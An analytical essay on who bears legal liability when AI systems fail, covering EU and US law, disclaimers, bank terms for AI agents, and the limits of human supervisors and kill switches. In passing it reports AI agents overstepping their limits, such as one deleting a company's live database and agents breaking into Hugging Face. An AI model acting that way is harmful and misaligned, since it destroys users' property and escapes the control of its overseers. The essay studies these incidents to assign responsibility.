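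On that reading, a company that knows its chatbot invents doses can't claim that an invented dose was undiscoverable, even if nobody could have predicted that particular error. The defence would protect a designer only if the best available testing would have missed that type of failure. The English ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU, but the defence in the new directive is very similar.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

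Even a proven defect leads to payment only for certain kinds of harm to individuals.

| Harm from a defective AI system | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Damage to someone's home or car | Yes, unless they use it only for work |
| Deletion of family photographs | Yes, if getting them back costs money or is impossible |
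| Deletion of a company's customer database | No |
| Money lost when an agent makes a bad purchase | No |
| An unfair rejection by a hiring program | No |
| A leak of private messages | No |

These exclusions matter a great deal for agents. PocketOS, the software firm whose live database an agent deleted, could not have used the directive, because it is a company and used the data for business. The executive in Matthias's lift example would get nothing under the directive for his missed meeting. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive covers injuries, while JPMorgan's clients bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes them. People with excluded losses can still sue under a contract, privacy or discrimination law, or national rules on negligence, but without the directive's help with proof.

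For the losses it covers, the directive allows no cap on the company's liability and no contract term that excludes it, though a court may reduce the payment if the injured person was also at fault. People have three years to sue from the time they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

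### Is one failure in 10,000 a defect?

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses, as its designer said it would. On one view, the failure is like a cracked bottle. The customer was entitled to a sound bottle and got a dangerous one, and the fact that the other 9,999 were fine is no defence. On the other view, the failure is like a known side effect of a good drug, which is part of the product's normal performance.

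The choice depends partly on what counts as the product. The directive treats the software as the product, and American lawyers suing AI companies have mostly attacked the design of the app. On that view, a court would have to judge the system as a whole, including the answers it gets right, because every customer gets the same model and a wrong answer comes from that model working as built. If each answer were a separate product, every harmful wrong answer would be a manufacturing defect and the designer would always pay.

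English judges have disagreed about this for physical products. The judge in the blood case compared an infected bag of blood with the cracked bottle. He held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood because people had not knowingly accepted the risk. He also held that it did not matter whether the authority could have avoided the infection. Wilkes v DePuy (2016) concerned an artificial hip with a steel part that snapped three years after surgery. A different judge criticised the approach in the blood case, pointed out that no medical product is completely safe, and found no defect. He thought a court could consider whether the maker could have avoided the risk, and at what cost.

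The failure rate alone can't determine whether a product is defective. No one would call a translation app defective for choosing an odd word once in 10,000 times, but if a car's brakes failed that often, a driver who braked 50 times a day could expect a failure within about 200 days, and no court would call that normal. Under the directive, people can expect especially high safety from products such as life-sustaining medical devices. Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, and a chatbot that recommends a hundred times the maximum dose has arguably malfunctioned as obviously as a bottle that explodes. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis is a harder case, because good doctors make such mistakes too.

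A good average safety record may not protect a designer from liability either. Suppose a driverless car from a fleet with an excellent record hits a pedestrian who was crossing in plain view on a clear day. A court would probably find a human driver negligent for this without asking about the driver's previous 20 years. If it held the car to the same standard, it could find a defect in a fleet that saves lives overall. That finding would not make the cars illegal, but the company would have to pay for the crash out of what it earns from the rest of the fleet.

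### Who should bear the loss when everyone was careful?

In the example with the $400,000 safeguard, $500,000 of harm remains each year after the company has taken all reasonable care. Negligence law leaves the victims to bear that loss. A full strict liability rule would shift it to the company by making the company pay for all harm from errors, whether or not the product was defective.

Strict liability would not make the company add the other safeguard, because spending $400,000 and paying $500,000 in compensation would still be cheaper than spending $700,000 and paying $250,000. But it could make the product unprofitable. If the product earns $700,000 a year before these costs, the company makes $300,000 under negligence and loses $200,000 under strict liability. If the product is also worth only $700,000 to its users, its costs exceed its benefits and it should be withdrawn, but only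 strict liability would lead the company to withdraw it. Suppose instead that the product is a free chatbot that earns $700,000 from advertising and gives its users $5 million of benefit. Strict liability would then remove a product whose benefits are several times its costs, because the company pays for the harm but collects only a small part of the benefit.

Under strict liability, a company pays for every injury, so it also gains from inventing cheaper safeguards, including ones that no court would have thought to demand. It gains nothing by hiding how little it tested, as long as victims can trace their injuries to the system. Under negligence, a company saves money by leaving out a precaution if nobody will discover the omission. However, users may check the system's answers less carefully if they know that the company will pay for injuries. This is a reason to reduce payments to careless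 users, as the directive allows.

Fairness is another argument for strict liability, since the company profits from the risk and can spread the cost over all its customers. The European Union calls liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technology, although its directive still requires a defect. The remaining $500,000 comes to five cents per use, and most people would probably rather pay that than face a small chance of losing $100,000. But the charge amounts to compulsory insurance. Customers who already have health insurance would pay twice for some of the protection, and lawyers would take a share of the money.

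Large or unpredictable payments could discourage innovation by keeping useful products off the market. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on a technology law blog, raised the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers would "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The vaccine industry gives this worry some support. In the 1980s lawsuits helped drive several American manufacturers out of the market, although vaccines prevented far more harm than they caused. But the cost in the example is a predictable five cents per use. A company that can't afford that is relying on its victims to subsidise it, unless its product has large benefits that it can't charge for. The European Union expects clearer liability rules to encourage the use of AI, partly because businesses will know what they could be liable for. There is little evidence yet for either prediction about AI.

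Insurance would help a small company that could not survive a single large claim, and a law could require it so that victims would be paid even if the company went bankrupt. Insurers could also charge safer companies less. But copies of one model can fail together, which makes them harder to insure. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about $10 million in claims a year and will rarely see more than $20 million. If a single flaw makes them all fail at once, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion and owes nothing in other years.

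A compensation fund is another option. The United States created one for vaccines in 1986 and finances it with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented. People with a listed injury whose symptoms began within a set time don't have to prove a defect, carelessness, or even that the vaccine caused the injury. The directive also lets member states use such funds when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A fund can pay quickly and keep a beneficial product on the market. But a flat levy charges a dangerous company no more than a safe one, so the levy should rise with the number and severity of a company's failures.

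The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim was a bystander, the injury was physical and the company earns most of what its product is worth. All three conditions hold when a commercial driverless taxi hits a pedestrian. A free medical chatbot in a country with few doctors meets perhaps one of them, and a compensation fund would suit it better.

### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

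In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that the product directive doesn't cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directive would have kept the requirement of fault, so a careful designer would not have had to pay, but it would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led to the harm. That could have helped a job applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejected.

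The European Parliament debated the withdrawal on 22 October 2026, and the parties that support the Commission's president disagreed. Stanciuc reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk rather than innovation and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

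Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the Act is enough for autonomous agents. But the Act mainly sets rules for preventing harm and lets regulators fine companies. It gives an injured person no compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because the product directive already treats a dangerous AI system much like a dangerous charger. The real gap concerns harm other than injury and damage to private property, and harm from systems that a company is still testing. Not everyone on the centre-right agrees with Kokalari. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that the German conservative Axel Voss is among the members who see gaps in the law.

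US proposals differ mainly in how badly a company must behave before it has to pay. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, with civil and criminal liability for developers and operators. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan covers developers who recklessly design an agent and users who recklessly deploy one. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence.

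A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Since most American injury claims rest on state law, victims could lose rights if the final wording of the override is broad. A House Democrat's draft would instead make it easier to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

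At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that existing state law is flexible enough to handle many AI cases, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Senator Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. Of these American proposals, only Ohm's is clearly meant to make a developer pay without proof of fault.

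## Does a warning move responsibility to the user?

A designer that might have to pay for rare failures can try to pass responsibility to the user. Usually, it puts a short notice under the text box saying that the system can make mistakes and that users should check important answers. If a user relies on a wrong answer without checking it, the designer can argue that the user knew the risk and accepted it, a defence lawyers call *assumption of risk*. The same defence is why an experienced skier who chooses a steep run usually can't make the resort pay for an ordinary fall.

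### Why the user might be responsible

Adults may decide which risks to take, and someone who uses a chatbot knowing that it sometimes invents facts has made such a decision. If designers were held responsible for every error regardless of any warning they gave, they might withdraw tools that many well-informed users would rather have.

The user also knows what depends on the answer, while the designer usually can't tell whether a mistranslated word would spoil a dinner order or a surgical consent form.

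Checking can also take little effort. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a chatbot invents one legal citation in 20, a lawyer who spends a minute looking up each citation will find an invented case every 20 minutes, on average, while the designer may need years of research to stop the model inventing them.

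Lawyers are the clearest example because their profession already requires this check. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing six fake judicial opinions generated by ChatGPT, and the judge fined them $5,000. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) traces the duty to rules older than chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind each filing. The American Bar Association's model rules require competence and diligence, and its Formal Opinion 512 directs lawyers to understand the limits of generative AI before using it for clients. Judges don't punish every lapse, and the penalty in Mata depended on the fact that the lawyers vouched for the cases after the court questioned them.

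The lawyer's duty exists because the client and the court rely on whoever signs the brief, so it would be the same if the lawyer had never seen a disclaimer. That duty doesn't relieve the designer of responsibility. Restrepo and colleagues argue that invented cases are a foreseeable result of how language models work, so lawyers can't claim to be surprised by them. They support this with a deliberately simplified model of one component of a language model, in which a run of correct text suddenly gives way to invented text. Real models are far more complicated, so this illustrates the argument more than it proves it. If lawyers can foresee the failure, the company that built the model can foresee it at least as well, and Restrepo and colleagues think that claims against such companies may become viable.

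### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot's warnings is about defamation, damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it made up a summary in which a radio host, Mark Walters, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

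The judge, Tracie Cason, gave three separate grounds, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and he had seen repeated disclaimers, including a notice below the text box that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's data. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

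The second ground concerns the designer's conduct, regardless of what the user knew. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise a company that ran a language model would be liable for every false output, however careful it was, and that would be strict liability. She also accepted an expert's evidence, which Walters had not tried to rebut, that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

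The ruling gives designers less support on warnings than it seems to. Riehl did not believe the false statement, so the warning and the other signs had helped prevent the harm. Cason did not have to decide who is responsible when a user sees the warning, believes the output anyway, and somebody suffers for it. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison fits cases where the listener believes the gossip. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects more people to believe false output, despite disclaimers, as AI becomes more accurate and they stop checking it.

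*Walters v. OpenAI* is a trial court decision that does not bind other courts, and two judgments in the summer of 2026 were less favourable to designers. In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Google argued that its warnings would have stopped any reasonable person from relying on the statements. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case because there was no evidence yet of which warning Google had shown to whom (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Starbuck also alleges that he had written to Google twice about false statements before its tools produced the ones he is suing over. If his letters described the same falsehoods, a general warning that errors happen would be a weak defence against his claim.

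A German court went further in June. It ordered Google to stop spreading certain false claims in its AI Overviews and held that advice to verify the answers did not protect the company, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The court reasoned in part that only Google could correct the system. Google said it would appeal. Tech Jack Solutions' *Munich Court Rules Google Liable for AI Overview Defamation, Disclaimer Defense Rejected* describes the order as a preliminary injunction by a Munich regional court, so a later ruling could still change the result.

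### What "can make mistakes" leaves out

The notice "this system can make mistakes" applies equally to a system that is wrong one time in ten and one that is wrong one time in a million. It also appears with every output, so it doesn't help users tell which ones to check.

Suppose a system makes one error in 10,000 outputs and a user needs a minute to check each output. Finding one error takes 10,000 minutes on average, or about 167 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $5,000, so checking everything is worthwhile only if an undetected error would cost more than that on average. If the system saves the user 30 seconds per output, checking takes twice as long as the time saved, and the user would do better to work without the system. If the designer advertises the time saved but also tells users to check everything, users can't follow that instruction and still save time.

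The argument that users can check outputs quickly is therefore strongest for systems that fail often. The lawyer needed 20 minutes to find an error when one citation in 20 was invented, but would need about four weeks of full-time work if the rate were one in 10,000. Checking may still be right when the stakes are high, as with drug doses, but the user then needs to know which outputs are risky.

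A more specific warning could greatly reduce the user's work. If the designer could flag 1 percent of outputs as doubtful, and those included 80 percent of the errors, the user would check 100 of every 10,000 outputs. Those checks would find 0.8 errors on average, or one error for every 125 minutes of checking. Undetected errors would fall to one in 50,000 outputs. Only the designer has the data to build and test such a flag. Building one may be hard, because the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were often no more confident when they succeeded than when they failed.

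Experiments also suggest that a warning's wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

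In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways to discourage blind trust, including a standing disclaimer. They asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate numbers from pictures. Each person answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. The measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but people generally did not get better at telling when to rely on the model. In some conditions, they grew more confident after making the wrong choice. A warning that makes people distrust all advice a little prevents some errors but also leads them to reject some right answers.

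Both experiments were short, and the participants met wrong answers far more often than once in 10,000. Someone who has seen the same notice beside thousands of correct answers will probably pay it less attention. (Research on human vigilance gives further reasons to expect this.)

### Warnings in place of a safer design

Safety engineers put warnings last, after removing a hazard and guarding against it, and American product law has moved towards the same order. Under the 1965 *Restatement*, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe for anyone who did was not defective. Under the *Restatement (Third)* of 1998, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place, because some people will never see the warning and others will be inattentive. If no safer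 design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in 1998 to a mechanic named Martinez, who had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. An illustrated label on the tyre warned people never to do this because the tyre could explode. It exploded and injured him badly. The court still upheld an award against the manufacturer because competitors already made tyres with a safer inner edge. Not every state follows this newer rule.

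Under that rule, the pharmacy chain could not defend its dosing chatbot with a notice telling users to ask a pharmacist if copying doses from the label was a reasonable alternative. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a clinic at New York University similarly urged the judge in Walters to ask whether OpenAI could have used another design that would have prevented the false statement.

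European law is similar. According to Recital 31 of the European Union's product liability directive, a warning is not "sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a company can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, so a designer has to expect that some people won't check. But the words "otherwise defective" leave room for argument, because a court decides how much safety the public can expect partly from how a company presents its product. An honest description of a chatbot's purpose can therefore affect whether it is defective. A "not for medical use" label would still be weak protection for a company that knows its customers ask medical questions every day.

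The moral argument from consent has the same limit. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts the small risk of infection that remains after proper precautions, but not the added risk from dirty instruments. Someone who uses a chatbot after reading that it can make mistakes has accepted, at most, the errors that would remain after careful design.

### People who never saw the warning

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has not agreed to the passenger's terms of use, nor has a patient agreed to the terms of a faulty classifier the clinic relied on. A warning to the user can protect these people if the user acts on it, as Riehl did, but it can't count as their consent.

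Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company wants more than $100 million. If the allegations are true, the company bore the loss, but any warning about errors was addressed to the customers, who could hire another installer. The company had no way to check what strangers were reading about it.

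Users may have no reason to check a system's answer, even when they could. In 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused his application because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had been negligent and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

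Air Canada suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Calabresi's test gives the same result. Moffatt could have checked with one click, but the airline had written the policy and could have checked the chatbot's answer once on behalf of every customer.

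The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't decide what effect a clear warning would have. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract with Moffatt but never gave the tribunal the relevant terms. Moffatt's claim was against Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot. Whether an airline can recover such a payment from its chatbot's developer depends mainly on the contract between them.

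### When an agent moves the wrong money

Contract terms can shift more responsibility to the user than a warning can, because they settle in advance who bears a loss. In the autumn of 2026, several large American banks told customers that account holders would be responsible for what AI agents did in their accounts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced terms on third-party AI tools that apply from 24 November to anyone who keeps using its online services. Customers are responsible for their agents' actions even when the agents make mistakes, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*. Citibank's new terms treat everything a customer's agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to a Korean news article by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

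JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, ActuIA reports. *You don’t want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it would not let "just any outside agent" in, and that a spokesperson said it blocks agents it detects using customers' credentials. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Bank of America more cautiously told customers they could be responsible, subject to consumer protection law.

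The banks' terms do not change the designer's responsibility. They move the loss from the bank to the customer, who then has to try to recover the money from the agent's designer, whose own terms may limit what it will pay. The banks do have a reasonable case for their terms, because they did not build or choose the agent, and a payment made with the right password may look like any other.

American law restricts such terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if the customer reports the problem quickly, and a contract can't waive that protection. CBA, which represents large American retail banks, argues that the protection may not apply when an AI agent makes the payment, because a customer who hands a payment card to another person may be liable for whatever that person spends. This comparison works fairly well for an agent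 that books the wrong flight, but it is much weaker when a thief breaks into the agent, since the customer never gave the thief anything. California is now examining whether the banks' terms are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Suppose an agent makes one wrong payment in 10,000, and each mistake costs $500 that nobody can recover. A customer whose agent makes 20 payments a month has about a 2.4 percent chance of losing $500 in a year. If the designer covered these losses, it would pay an average of $12 per customer per year and would save money by making the agent more accurate. The customer can't make the agent more accurate, but can limit the damage by connecting it to an account with a small balance. A company can build in similar limits. Hong reports that Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers trade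 through ChatGPT and other AI models, but the customer has to approve each trade and the models can't withdraw money.

### When a warning does count

Suppose a program writes up doctors' notes from recordings. Its designer warns each doctor that it gets a drug name wrong in about one recording in 200, mostly when two people talk at once, and that she should check the drug names against the recording before signing. The program marks every drug name and plays the matching few seconds of sound. If a doctor signs without listening and a patient gets the wrong drug, much of the responsibility is the doctor's.

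This warning is specific, because it describes the failure, its rate and the circumstances. The doctor can also act on it, because the check takes seconds and catches the error in time. A notice that the program "may contain inaccuracies" would be neither specific nor possible to act on, and would leave most of the responsibility with the designer.

The user must also have *understood* the danger, and accepting a long list of terms with one click is poor evidence of that. Under the 1965 *Restatement*, a user who discovered a defect, understood the danger and unreasonably went ahead could not recover damages, but one who had merely failed to discover the defect still could. Many American states now divide the loss according to fault instead. If a court finds a user 40 percent at fault for a $100,000 injury, the user recovers $60,000.

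Acceptance must also be voluntary. In 1963 California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a patient's agreement not to sue a hospital for negligence, because the hospital had made signing it a condition of admission and he was in no position to bargain. A job applicant who has to use an employer's AI interviewer, or a doctor whose hospital allows no time to check notes against recordings, has little more choice than that patient did. Much of the blame for the doctor's unchecked notes belongs to the hospital.

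Finally, a warning counts as acceptance of a loss only if it reaches the person at risk. The designer's warning gave the doctor a duty to check, but the patient never saw it, so she did not accept the loss. She can still bring a claim against the doctor, and against the designer if the program was defective.

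## Does a kill switch or a human supervisor move it?

A warning leaves the user to work out what to do about an error, but a stop control, such as a kill switch or a steering wheel that lets a driver take over, gives someone the means to end it. The designer can then argue that whoever could have stopped the system but did not is responsible for what it did next.

Responsibility sometimes falls on the person who can stop the machine. Suppose a packaging machine starts up while a worker's hand is inside it. A colleague sees the danger and has the stop button within reach, but he finishes reading a text message before he presses it. He deserves blame whatever the designer did wrong, because he knew what was happening and could have prevented the injury.

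The argument works here because the colleague noticed the danger, had time to act before the hand was crushed, and had the authority to stop the machine with a button that worked. If any one of these conditions had been missing, it would be much harder to blame him. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds, so a kill switch would have helped only someone who was already watching and guessed what was coming. An intern who could lose her job for halting a production line has very little authority to stop it, even if she has a button.

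### How many failures does a supervisor stop?

Suppose a supervisor notices half of a system's failures in time, and the stop control works 90 percent of the time. The supervisor then stops 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent, of the failures, and the other 55 percent get through. If the system fails once in 10,000 uses, adding the supervisor reduces harmful failures to about one in 18,000 uses. If the supervisor also feels free to use the stop control only four times out of five, 64 percent of the failures get through.

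Improving the button would hardly help. Even with a perfect button and a supervisor who always feels free to press it, half of the failures would still get through, because the supervisor notices only half of them. If the supervisor noticed 90 percent, only 19 percent of failures would get through, with no other improvement. The calculation also assumes that noticing and stopping fail independently, but in an emergency the same fault can trigger a confusing set of alarms and make the controls harder to use.

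An engineer can find out how often a kill switch works by pressing it a thousand times. It is harder to measure how often a human supervisor will notice a failure, and psychologists have found that people are bad at spotting rare events.

### Looking for rare events

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper.

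People do even worse with rarer targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a game in which players looked for illegal items in X-ray images of luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found those 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

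Some of these misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. They can catch such mistakes if the experimenter lets them correct their last answer. A delay before an agent's action takes effect could give a supervisor the same chance, but a driver about to hit something doesn't have that time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect outside the laboratory, in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards, and notes that researchers have had trouble reducing it.

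A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a failure rate of 0.01 percent, one-fifteenth of the cut-off for the rarest items in the luggage game. Supervising an AI system differs from searching a picture for a few seconds, so supervisors may not catch exactly 27 percent of its failures. But a designer who expects them to catch nearly all needs strong evidence.

Supervisors also stop looking. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that both experts and beginners become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency is partly a sensible use of limited attention. If a machine has been right 5,000 times in a row, watching it will usually achieve nothing, and the other tasks still need doing.

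Even a professional crew can fail to notice a malfunction in time to prevent a fatal crash. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. The automatic thrust control malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot switched itself off, they could not recover.

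### Experiments with AI

Supervisors of AI systems often have to judge whether an answer is right, which is harder than spotting a weapon in a suitcase. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

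| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, though, and a real product with so many errors might soon lose its users' trust. *From model failure to system harm* cites another experiment, in which a systematically biased AI reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

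A supervisor may not notice when a system gets worse over time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested this with 48 physicians using a diagnostic AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Afterwards, only six reported noticing the decline, though 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. The physicians' average trust in the system fell a little, so some may have sensed a problem without being able to name it, but a vague unease is unlikely to make a busy doctor switch a system off.

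Software developers have similar trouble. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident in its work but missed defects that produced no error message. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the specific defects.

Many companies nevertheless depend on people to catch errors. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems that Wang and colleagues also cite, 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation. In the same survey, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so the reviewer had only a short record to check. But a system's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much checking it needs. In another study, two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 percent of their work to reach the same reliability.

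### Why fewer errors can make a worse supervisor

When engineers make a system more reliable, its supervisor sees fewer failures and gets less practice dealing with them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and argues that overseeing them weakens the skills that oversight requires. A programmer who spends two years approving an agent's code may become slower at finding the faults the agent leaves behind.

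The results from the luggage game illustrate how much this could matter. If a system makes 200 errors in every 10,000 outputs and its supervisor misses 8 percent of them, 16 get through. If the designer then reduces the errors to ten, but the supervisor now misses 73 percent of them, about seven get through. Making a twentieth as many errors only about halves the number that do harm.

The improved system is still safer, so this is no reason to keep errors common. But the designer can't advertise a failure rate that assumes supervisors will catch the same share of errors as before. Blaming the supervisor for a particular miss also becomes less reasonable, because most people in the same job would have missed it too.

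False alarms cause a further problem. If the supervisor wrongly stops 1 percent of good outputs, a system that fails once in 10,000 uses will produce about 100 mistaken stops for every real failure, compared with about one for a system that fails once in 100 uses. A manager who sees 100 mistaken stops in a row will probably tell the supervisor to stop fewer outputs, which leaves the supervisor with less authority than the job description implies.

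A designer can test a human supervisor in the same way as a checking model, by planting errors among the real outputs. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If supervisors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the designer can roughly estimate that they catch 60 percent of real ones. That estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to notice. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may help supervisors stay alert.

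### The Uber test car and the moral crumple zone

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake. According to Htin, Vasquez was streaming the talent show *The Voice* on a phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

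Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never correctly predicted where she was going. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

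Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system that they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it. Htin gives the example of social workers who use software to judge which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates.

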